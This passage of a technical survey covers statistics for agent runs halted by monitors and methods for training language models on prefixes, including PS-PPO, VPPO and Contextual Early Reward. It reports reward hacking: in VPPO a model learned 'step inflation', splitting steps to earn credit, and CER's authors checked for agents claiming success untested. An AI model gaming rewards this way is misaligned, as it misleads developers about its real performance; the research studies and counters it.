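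The choice of method therefore depends on the question, and *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) recommends choosing it before the trial begins. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, says the main estimate should have little or no bias.

The same selection effect occurs with agents when a developer picks the prefixes with the highest estimated values. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used sampled runs to choose points from which an agent should restart, then tested 30 of these choices with 240 fresh runs. The predicted success rate was 45% and the actual rate was 39%, compared with 26% for continuing. Restarting gained 13 points instead of the predicted 19. Chance could explain the 6-point gap, but the pattern is consistent with selection. In 13 cases,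 the chosen point was the start of the task. The fresh runs did worse than predicted in nine of these and better in none.

### Halted runs have no outcome

Halting runs that look likely to fail is closer to stopping a trial for futility. According to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, trials that stop for futility tend to underestimate the treatment's benefit. But a halted run has no outcome, while a stopped trial still has results from the patients it treated.

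Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 500 would succeed. A monitor halts 300 of them, including 30 that would have succeeded. Its false alarm rate is 30/500, or 6%, and it catches 270 of the 500 failures. The developer sees 700 finished runs with 470 successes, and can calculate the agent's success rate in two obvious ways:

- Counting the halted runs as failures gives 470/1,000 = 47%.
- Leaving them out gives 470/700 = 67%.

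Both figures are wrong, and more runs would not correct them. The second is much less accurate because it leaves out 270 failures along with the 30 successes. A developer who used the second figure to compare two versions of an agent might favor the one whose monitor halted more runs. Recording a predicted outcome for each halted run, as Shi and colleagues do for benchmarks, replaces these biases with the predictor's errors.

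The developer can do better by letting a random tenth of the halted runs finish. On average, 30 runs finish and 3 of them succeed. Each success stands for ten, so the estimated total is 470 + 3 × 10 = 500, which gives the correct rate of 50%. The developer also learns that the monitor is halting about 30 runs that would have succeeded, which they could not otherwise have known.

The number of successes in this small sample varies. If each halted run has an independent 10% chance of finishing, the standard error of the estimated total is

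$$\sqrt{30 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1}} = 16.4 \text{ runs},$$

or 1.6 percentage points. Nearly nine times in ten, between one and five of the 30 lost successes turn up in the sample, and the estimate falls between 48% and 52%. This is the error in estimating how these 1,000 runs would have ended. As an estimate of the agent's long-run success rate, the figure has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.6 if every run had finished.

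With few runs, the correction can add more error than it removes. In this example, counting halted runs as failures makes the estimate 3 points too low regardless of the number of runs, while the sampling error grows from 3 points at 300 runs to 5.2 at 100.

### Weighting the runs that finish

The general method is *inverse-probability weighting*. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if run $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $F_i$ be 1 if the run finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the monitoring system lets it finish. The estimated success rate over $n$ runs is

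$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{F_i Y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Runs that the monitor doesn't halt have $\pi_i = 1$. The others have $\pi_i = 0.1$ in the example, so each one that finishes counts ten times. Because $F_i/\pi_i$ averages 1, every run counts once on average.

The probability of letting a halted run finish can vary by task. Suppose 60 of the 300 halted runs are on hard tasks, where 40% would have succeeded, and only 2.5% of the other 240 would have. The developer could let each hard-task run finish with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/16. On average, 30 runs would still finish, but the standard error would fall from 1.6 to 1.3 points because more of the completed runs would come from the group with most of the lost successes.

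A *doubly robust* estimate also uses a prediction $m_i$ of each run's chance of success:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[m_i + \frac{F_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - m_i)\right].$$

It first fills in the prediction for every run, then corrects the total using the runs that finished. Suppose the predictor gives every halted run a 30% chance of success, three times the true rate. The predictions add 90 successes. Among the 30 halted runs that finish, the predictions add up to 9 successes, but only 3 occur, so the correction is 10 × (3 − 9) = −60. The total for the halted runs is then 90 − 60 = 30, the correct number.

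The estimate is also right on average when the probabilities are wrong but the predictions are right. Suppose a software fault lets only a twentieth of the halted runs finish, while the developer still gives each finished run a weight of ten. Simple weighting then gives an average estimate of 15 lost successes instead of 30. With a correct prediction of 10%, the doubly robust method starts from 30 and adds a correction that averages zero. If both the probabilities and the predictions are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be wrong on average too.

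Both methods require that every halted run had some chance of finishing, a condition statisticians call *positivity*. Suppose a spending cap always ends 100 of the 300 halted runs, including 10 that would have succeeded, and the random tenth comes only from the other 200. Weighting then gives 49% on average, however many runs the developer collects. The doubly robust method can predict outcomes for those 100 runs, but the developer can never check whether the predictions are right. An ordinary monitor with a fixed threshold creates this problem for every run it halts.

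### Using partial records in a trial

*Interim Monitoring of Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials Using Partial Information* (Manschot, Laber and Davidian, 2022) applies these methods to trials that randomize patients more than once. Its main example is a trial of ways to help breast cancer patients manage pain. The trial first randomizes patients to either five sessions with a therapist or one. After eight weeks, it randomizes them again, with options that depend on whether their pain has fallen by 30%. The aim is to compare complete strategies, such as "five sessions, then maintenance if they help and two more sessions if they don't."

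The researchers simulated this trial with 284 planned patients and an interim analysis on day 500. By then, 51.4% of the planned patients had enrolled and 34.9% had finished, so 68% of enrolled patients had finished. A patient has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of receiving the treatments that a given strategy calls for. With simple weighting, each finished patient who followed the strategy counts for 1/(0.25 × 0.68), or about six, enrolled patients, and everyone else's results go unused.

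Manschot and colleagues' estimator is doubly robust and also uses partial records. It predicts the final outcome from each patient's record so far. The model for early records is trained partly on the predictions for later ones, much as some reward models are trained to score prefixes.

In a larger simulation, a trial needed 1,212 patients for 80% power with simple weighting and 869 with the new estimate. Nearly all of this reduction came from using predictions for patients who had finished, which alone lowered the number to 872. The partial records mattered more at the interim analysis. With 1,213 planned patients and Pocock's thresholds, 30% of trials correctly stopped early with simple weighting, 34% with predictions based on finished patients, and 40% with the partial records included.

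The method works because the trial's designers chose the randomization probabilities and therefore know them. It also assumes that patients' enrollment dates are unrelated to their health, so the unfinished patients are not a sicker group. Halted runs, by contrast, are unfinished because they looked bad. A developer can compensate for this by randomly letting some of them finish, with probabilities it sets and records.

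Runs still in progress can also bias the data. Manschot and colleagues assume a fixed time between stages, but agent runs vary in length. If failing runs tend to take longer, the runs finished by a deadline will include too many successes.

### Retraining on the runs that survive

When a developer deploys a monitor such as Liang and colleagues' StopLoss and later retrains it on new data, the runs it stopped have no outcomes, so its false alarms are missing from the data. The following examples are inferences from the statistics of missing data, not measurements on language models.

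Suppose the developer sets the threshold so that the monitor halts 6% of successful runs, and every month sets it again using the successful runs that finished. None of them crossed the old threshold, so the monitor seems to have no false alarms, and the developer lowers the bar for halting until 6% of them would cross it. The monitor now halts 6% of the remaining 94% as well, for a total of 11.6%. If the agent and the monitor's scores stay the same, the false alarm rate after $k$ rounds is

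$$1 - 0.94^k,$$

which is 27% after five rounds and 46% after ten. The developer's own measurement says 6% every time.

Retraining can also spread a mistake to earlier prefixes. Suppose runs that begin by rewriting a file succeed 22% of the time. After the rewrite, the agent runs tests. Half the time they go well and the chance of success rises to 34%; otherwise it falls to 10%. A monitor that halts runs with less than a 20% chance of success halts only those whose tests go badly, which loses 5 successes in every 100 runs. If the developer counts the halted runs as failures, runs that begin with a rewrite appear to succeed only 17% of the time. The retrained monitor then halts all of them immediately and loses all 22 successes. After that, no run that begins this way finishes, so new data can't correct the error.

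Leaving out the halted runs causes the opposite mistake. The data then include only rewrites whose tests went well, so a rewrite appears to succeed 34% of the time. A monitor trained on these data would overestimate the chance of success from early prefixes and let more failing runs continue.

The closest evidence from language models comes from Gill and colleagues, who replayed early stopping on finished attempts before using it in live training, so they could compare each predicted reward with the true one. When the predictor stopped attempts at a confidence of 0.8, the predicted rewards made the average for a group of attempts 0.04 too low. At 0.9, the average was 0.01 to 0.03 too low. A predictor that compared new attempts with ones completed earlier in the same training run was no more biased than one that used a fixed set of examples. But the replay did not repeatedly retrain the predictor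 on the attempts it had not stopped.

In their live training, Gill and colleagues also required that at least four attempts run to completion. These forced completions can reveal false alarms if they include attempts that the predictor would have stopped. To correct the bias by weighting, the developer must also choose the forced completions at random and record each one's probability of being chosen.

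The developer can also use these weights in retraining. In the example with 1,000 runs, the 3 halted runs that finish and succeed would each count as ten successes when the developer resets the threshold, so on average they would stand in for all 30 lost successes. But three runs are too few to set a threshold reliably. Collecting 50 such successes would take about 17,000 runs at the same rate, or about 1,700 if the developer let every halted run finish.

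## Training on unfinished trajectories

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts to change the model that produces the responses. A training method can learn from only part of each response but wait for the final verdict, or it can reward prefixes directly. Waiting avoids errors in predicting the verdict, but the model has to finish every response. Prefix rewards provide more feedback and can make it possible to stop responses early, but the model can learn to exploit flaws in the rewards.

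### One reward for every token

The usual methods for training reasoning models give every token in a response the same credit. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model generates several responses to a prompt, and each token receives its response's final reward minus the group's average. If two of eight responses succeed, every token in those two gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25.

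This is crude, but it pushes the model in the right direction on average. Suppose the next token is either $a$, with probability $p$, or $b$. A *policy gradient* update raises the log-probability of whichever token the model chose, in proportion to the reward. If $\nabla p$ is the change in the model's parameters that raises $p$ fastest, the average update is

$$p\,V(a)\,\frac{\nabla p}{p} \;-\; (1-p)\,V(b)\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} \;=\; \big(V(a)-V(b)\big)\nabla p.$$

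The right-hand side is how the success rate changes when the model chooses $a$ more often. If both tokens lead to success 90% of the time, the two updates cancel in the long run. So a token that doesn't affect success doesn't become more likely, even without subtracting an average, though subtracting one reduces the noise in the updates.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the match is no longer exact. The division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail.

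The noise can still be severe. Suppose half of all responses succeed, and four of the eight in a group contain a phrase that has no effect on success. By chance alone, the difference between the success rates with and without the phrase has a standard deviation of 0.35. The model learns to use or avoid the phrase depending on which rate happened to be higher, and correcting this takes many more groups.

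### Updating on random prefixes

Prefix-Sampling PPO, Hwang and Kim's method in *PS-PPO* (2026), rewards each finished response but updates the model only on the tokens before a random cutoff. It multiplies the update for token $t$ by $1/\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is the probability that the token comes before the cutoff. This is inverse-probability weighting again, so the average update is the same as for the full response.

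The method keeps tokens more often where the outcome is still uncertain and the update is likely to be large. Hwang and Kim had a model finish math solutions 32 times from various points and found that the success rate often leveled off well before the end. If the rate doesn't level off on a given problem, the updates become noisier but remain correct on average.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an average of 128 tokens per update, PS-PPO scored 85.0% on MATH500, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses whole responses, scored 85.2%. Each update took 1.77 seconds with PS-PPO and 3.23 seconds with DAPO. When responses could be up to 4,096 tokens long, PS-PPO's updates were 3.3 times as fast as DAPO's. These times exclude generating the responses, which takes the same time for both methods.

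Always cutting at token 512 gave 83.3%, even though it allowed up to four times as many tokens per update. This may be due to bias, since the model never learns from anything after the cut. Choosing the cutoff uniformly at random, and weighting the tokens to correct the bias, still gave only 83.6%. In a response of 1,024 tokens, this method keeps the last token one time in 1,024 and multiplies its contribution by 1,024 when it does, so the update can be too noisy to be useful even though it is unbiased.

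### Rewarding changes in a score

A score for each prefix could reduce the noise by showing where a response improved. The difficulty is to add such scores without changing what the model is trying to achieve. Ng, Harada and Russell solved this in 1999 with *potential-based shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each prefix a number, called its potential, and set the potential to zero once the response is over. Each step then earns the change in potential, in addition to any ordinary reward. For a response with three steps, the extra rewards add up to

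$$[\Phi_1 - \Phi_0] + [\Phi_2 - \Phi_1] + [0 - \Phi_2] = -\Phi_0.$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, or *telescope*. What remains depends only on the prompt, so the extra rewards can't make one response better than another.

Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.5. A successful response goes through 0.7 and 0.4, and a failed one through 0.8 and 0.9.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3, including the final reward | Total |
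|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful response | +0.2 | −0.3 | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Failed response | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | −0.5 |

The totals differ by 1, as they would without shaping, so the best policy stays the best even if the potentials are badly wrong.

If the potentials are the true values, each entry in the table is also the advantage of that step. A learner can then credit a step with its own entry and ignore what happens later, which removes most of the noise. But this shortcut needs accurate potentials, because the guarantee applies only to the totals.

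A method such as GRPO, which assigns a response's total reward to every token, does not benefit from shaping. Shaping adds the same $-\Phi_0$ to the total for every response to a prompt, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

Setting the last potential to zero is essential. If the last step's reward instead includes the change from the previous potential to the scorer's rating of the finished response, that rating becomes part of the total reward. Training then rewards the model for writing responses that the scorer overrates.

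Adding the prefix scores themselves, instead of their changes, causes a more obvious problem, because a long failed solution can earn more than a short correct one. A correct solution with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would earn 2.4 from those scores and 1 for its answer, for a total of 3.4. A solution that failed after ten steps, each with a score of 0.5, would earn 5.

Averaging the scores removes the direct incentive to add steps, but the result can still be worse than using no scores. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a published method that mixes the average score from a process reward model with the final reward. Across eight math benchmarks, the method averaged 31.8%, 35.2% and 39.8% with three Qwen models, while GRPO using only final answers averaged 33.7%, 36.6% and 42.9%.

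### Comparing each prefix with the one before

*WS-GRPO* (Mundada, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses prefix comparisons to discourage needlessly long reasoning. The authors train a preference model on pairs of complete solutions, one correct and one incorrect. During reinforcement learning, the model compares each prefix of a solution with the same prefix plus one more sentence. The estimated probability that the longer version is better becomes a reward for continuing. The method combines these rewards into one number for the whole solution, adjusts it for length, and adds a tenth of it to the reward for a correct answer.

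The preference model's training doesn't match this use. It learned from separate finished solutions, never from a text and its own beginning.

Adding up probabilities also rewards sentences that contribute nothing. A perfect forecaster would give a sentence that leaves the chance of success unchanged a 50% probability of being an improvement, so the sentence would earn 0.5. Adding up the log-odds of the same comparisons would avoid this. With success-or-failure outcomes, the log-odds equal $\text{logit}(V_t) - \text{logit}(V_{t-1})$, which is zero for such a sentence and telescopes over the solution. WS-GRPO instead needs its length adjustments to keep the model from padding.

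Those adjustments seem to have had the largest effect on the results. With two Qwen models and four sets of questions, the trained models averaged between 2.00 and 2.17 reasoning steps in all eight cases, whether the questions concerned science, common sense or mathematics. In six cases, their responses were 18% to 93% shorter than the shortest baseline's. But their accuracy was 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points below the best baseline's in all eight.

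A model that had learned when to stop would presumably use more steps on harder questions. The length may be uniform because the method divides the reward for progress by the number of steps. A one-step solution receives none of this reward because it has no steps to compare. A two-step solution has one comparison and the smallest divisor of any solution that can receive the reward. Two steps is also below the three to six steps that the length penalty was supposed to favor.

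Mundada and colleagues prove that their preference model approaches one trained on step-by-step annotations as the data grow. The proof assumes that, for any given solution, the final label equals the true quality of the steps on average. Since a written solution is already either right or wrong, this amounts to assuming that the final label always matches the quality of the steps. The theorem therefore can't establish whether they match, which is what a developer would most want to know.

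### Protecting the part before the first error

Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the steps.

They also looked for evidence that these beginnings are useful. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model got 32 new attempts from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 72% chance of failing all 32 attempts, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024, even if the beginnings gave no help.

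Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), a training method, uses a process reward model only to find the first wrong step. Every token in a correct solution gets a credit of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the group's average.

Suppose one of four solutions is correct, and each of the other three makes its first error a third of the way through. The group average is (1 + 3 × 0.5/3)/4 = 0.375.

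| | Ordinary credit | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +0.75 | +0.625 |
| Failed solution, before the error | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Failed solution, from the error onward | −0.25 | −0.375 |

VPPO can also learn from a group in which every solution fails, while GRPO gives every solution in such a group zero credit. Liu and colleagues analyze an idealized problem in which the model must make $H$ correct choices in a row. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning from final answers takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while learning from their reward takes at most about $H$. For 20 choices, these bounds are roughly 52,000 and 20 samples.

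With the three models, VPPO averaged 35.4%, 38.0% and 44.8% on the eight benchmarks, 1.4 to 1.9 points above GRPO in each case. The scorer was therefore still useful for locating errors, even though it performed badly when its ratings were averaged into the reward.

But the first version led to reward hacking. The model numbered its own steps and learned to split one large step into many small ones. Text that would have belonged to a large wrong step then counted as several small correct steps and earned credit. Liu and colleagues call this *step inflation*. They reduced it by withholding credit from the last part of the correct prefix, a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that this length is a heuristic and that the method still depends on how the model divides its response into steps.

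Even with perfect error detection, VPPO changes the training goal because its rewards don't telescope. Suppose one approach succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise goes wrong at the first step, while another succeeds 40% of the time but always starts correctly. If a failed response with a correct start gets a bonus of 0.5, the first approach averages 0.6 and the second averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A small enough bonus would reverse this order, but no positive bonus ranks every pair of approaches by success rate.

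### Contextual Early Reward

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) go further and train coding agents on runs that stop before any final verdict exists. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), scores a group of unfinished runs with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for the task. For example, the criteria might include finding the faulty code and testing the change. A language model rates each run on every criterion, citing evidence from the run, and the run's score is the weighted average of these ratings.

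CER can choose the best run in a group as long as its scores are in the right order. For training, the gaps between scores also matter, because they affect the size of each update. But an error that shifts every score by the same amount cancels out, because training subtracts the group's average from each score.

#### Choosing which runs to continue

Yao and colleagues first used CER to guide a search. Every 20 steps, CER ranks the agent's eight candidate continuations, and the search extends the best one. The judge compares the candidates side by side and uses lessons from other tasks where earlier rubrics misjudged the results.

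On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 67.6% with CER after 60 steps of guided search. The best competing method, which read eight complete runs and picked one, reached 63.4%. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the figures were 71.4% and 69.4%. CER's lead was 21 tasks with Nemotron and 10 with Qwen.

With Nemotron, stopping the search after 20 steps succeeded 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a single run. It used 26% more tokens than a single run, but 15.3% of the tokens the best competitor needed.

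The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the scores, because CER's candidates came from a guided search while the competitors' candidates came from independent runs. On tasks where no candidate had finished by step 20, CER had a smaller lead over the same competitor with Nemotron (62.9% to 61.1%) and trailed it with Qwen (63.7% to 64.8%). CER may also do less well on unfamiliar software projects, because between 51% and 60% of the lessons it retrieved came from other tasks in the same project.

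#### Training without final verdicts

For training, Yao and colleagues built the rubrics differently. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared finished runs of each task with their test results and wrote criteria that separated good runs from bad ones. The researchers then adjusted the weights of the criteria to match the test results. During reinforcement learning, every run stopped by turn 40, and a cheaper model scored it with the prepared rubric, without using the final tests.

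Three separate experiments, or *folds*, each used 250 tasks to train Qwen 3.5 9B and 200 to test it. TMax is an existing method that rewards complete runs based on software test results. TMax-40 also waits for those results but updates the model only on the first 40 turns.

| Method | Runs continue to the end | Source of reward | Turns used for updates | Test tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
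| No further training | – | – | – | 44.5 |
| TMax | Yes | Software tests | All | 49.7 |
| TMax-40 | Yes | Software tests | First 40 | 49.8 |
| CER | No | Rubric | First 40 | 51.6 |

CER used 52.7% fewer tokens during reinforcement learning than TMax, including those used for judging. That figure excludes the finished runs and the work of the stronger model that produced the rubrics. The saving is therefore largest for a developer who already has finished runs or will reuse the rubrics many times.

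The control, TMax-40, did no better than TMax, so leaving out the later turns doesn't explain CER's higher score. The difference probably comes from the rubric, which also contains the judgment of a much stronger model.

The 1.9-point lead is uncertain. On the first fold, CER solved 52.7% and TMax 49.7%, a gap of 3.0 points, so the gap on the other two folds averaged about 1.4. The reported 95% confidence intervals are about one point either way, but they reflect only repeated testing of the same trained models, and a second training run might give a different result. TMax's original training used 14,600 tasks, so 250 may be too few to show what final verdicts can achieve.

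#### Agreement with the final tests

Yao and colleagues let the stopped runs finish so that they could compare the rubric's rankings with the final results. Across 21,938 pairs of runs from the same group with different final results, the rubric ranked the better run higher only 60.9% of the time. The average rate varied between 53.9% and 70.1% during training.

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are bad. If two prefixes have values of 0.6 and 0.5, even a perfect forecaster would agree with only 60% of such pairs. A poor judge comparing very different prefixes could also reach 60%.

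A learner can use weak signals if their errors are unrelated. If 100 independent comparisons are each right 60.9% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But a consistent bias in the judge doesn't average out, as Yao and colleagues prove for training updates.

The rubric also provides feedback when the final tests do not. TMax had to discard 34.3% of its groups because every run received the same reward, while CER discarded 9.9%. In 40.5% of the groups CER learned from, all eight runs would eventually have succeeded or all would have failed. Some of the rubric's rankings within these groups are probably correct, since a run with a 25% chance of success can fail just like one with a 5% chance. But the final results can't confirm these rankings.

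#### Checks for reward hacking

Yao and colleagues found no sign that agents learned to submit early or to claim success without testing. With CER, 27.1% of runs submitted within 40 turns, compared with 32.7% for TMax, and the share didn't rise during training. Claims of success in runs that had not executed any program were rare with every method, at 0.4% to 0.6%. The researchers checked for only these two behaviors, and the second check relied on simple text patterns.

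Another test found a weakness that an agent could exploit if runs stopped at different points. A judge separately scored each of 500 complete Nemotron runs every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, though the average of the correct values would have stayed roughly constant. The judge gave runs higher scores as they got longer, and its predictions of success became much less accurate. Yao and colleagues conclude that CER can be used to compare runs at the same turn but not to reward progress from one turn to the next.

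Stopping even earlier gave worse results. On the first fold, agents trained on runs of 10, 20 and 30 turns solved 48.1%, 48.3% and 49.8% of the test tasks, compared with 52.7% for 40 turns. In a sample of this agent's runs, the first edit typically came at step 22 and the first test of an edit at step 28, so a 20-turn prefix often contains little besides exploration.

### How many whole-run labels a learner needs

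The experiments leave open how much a learner loses, in principle, by seeing only final verdicts. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answer this for a learner with a fixed set of recorded runs. Each run has $H$ steps, every step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the only label is a noisy measurement of the total. To find a policy whose expected total is within $\epsilon$ of the best, their algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to

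$$\frac{H^4 C}{\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $C$ measures how well the recorded runs cover what the best policy would do.

A rough argument explains the fourth power. Errors can add up over $H$ steps, so the learner must know the effect of each choice to within $\epsilon/H$. The noise in a run's total can be as large as $H$, and averaging it down to $\epsilon/H$ takes about $(H^2/\epsilon)^2 = H^4/\epsilon^2$ runs.

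No algorithm can improve on the fourth power in general. When the learner sees the reward for each step, the lower limit is $H^3/\epsilon^2$, so using one label per run can multiply the number of runs needed by the number of steps. Ren and Xie prove the fourth-power limit with an example that has two actions per step and no randomness in what follows them, so the extra runs are due to the labels alone.

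If people choose between pairs of runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, their preferences lead to the same dependence on $H$, with an additional factor that depends on how clearly the choices reflect differences in the total.

Learning can take far more runs when a run succeeds only if every step is right. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, and the choices in the recorded runs were random. About one run in a million succeeds, and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. For this kind of problem, Ren and Xie prove that the number of runs any learner needs grows like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 20 steps, a learner needs at least 262,144 runs to bring the average shortfall in its success rate below one-eighth.

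Language models usually avoid this extreme because they don't start by choosing at random. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of runs, so it has many successes to learn from. The exponential scaling matters more for problems that a model almost never solves, and VPPO's partial credit should also help most on those problems.

The upper limit depends on three assumptions. The learner's set of possible reward functions must include the true one, its value functions must be able to represent the intermediate calculations, and the recorded runs must include the situations that the best policy would reach. The last condition is hard to meet for text. If the best policy makes each of ten choices 75% of the time and the recorded policy makes each 50% of the time, the resulting prefix is about 58 times ($1.5^{10}$) as common under the best policy. $C$ is then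 at least that large, and the number of runs the algorithm needs grows in proportion to $C$.

### Scores that go out of date

Reinforcement learning creates this mismatch because each update changes the continuation policy. A scorer trained before the updates, whether a rubric or a value model such as TCRM, still reflects how the old model would have finished the response.

Yao and colleagues saw signs of this. After they adjusted the weights, the rubrics agreed with 72.9% of held-out pairs from the original runs, compared with 60.9% during training. These figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the held-out pairs came from runs that had also supplied pairs for the adjustment, but the researchers name the changing policy as one reason for the drop. Lessons also depended on the model that produced them. In the search experiments, Nemotron's lessons lowered Qwen's results by 5 to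 7 points on a sample of 100 tasks.

Old scores do the most harm when training changes which of two prefixes is more likely to lead to success. Suppose a coding agent can start by patching one function or by rewriting a module. At first, patches succeed 60% of the time and rewrites 30%, because the agent rarely finishes a rewrite properly. Training then improves the agent's later steps, and the rates rise to 65% for patches and 80% for rewrites. A scorer that still uses the old rates will keep rewarding patches, and the agent will make fewer and fewer rewrites.

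With potential-based shaping, the same outdated scores would do less harm because they would cancel in the total, and the final results would still favor rewrites. PS-PPO avoids the problem because every response receives a new verdict. A method that stops runs early has to finish some of them to detect the change. Detecting a difference between 65% and 80% with 80% power takes about 135 finished runs of each kind. If the agent now starts only 5% of its runs with a rewrite, getting 135 of those takes about 2,700 runs, and the policy may have changed again by then.
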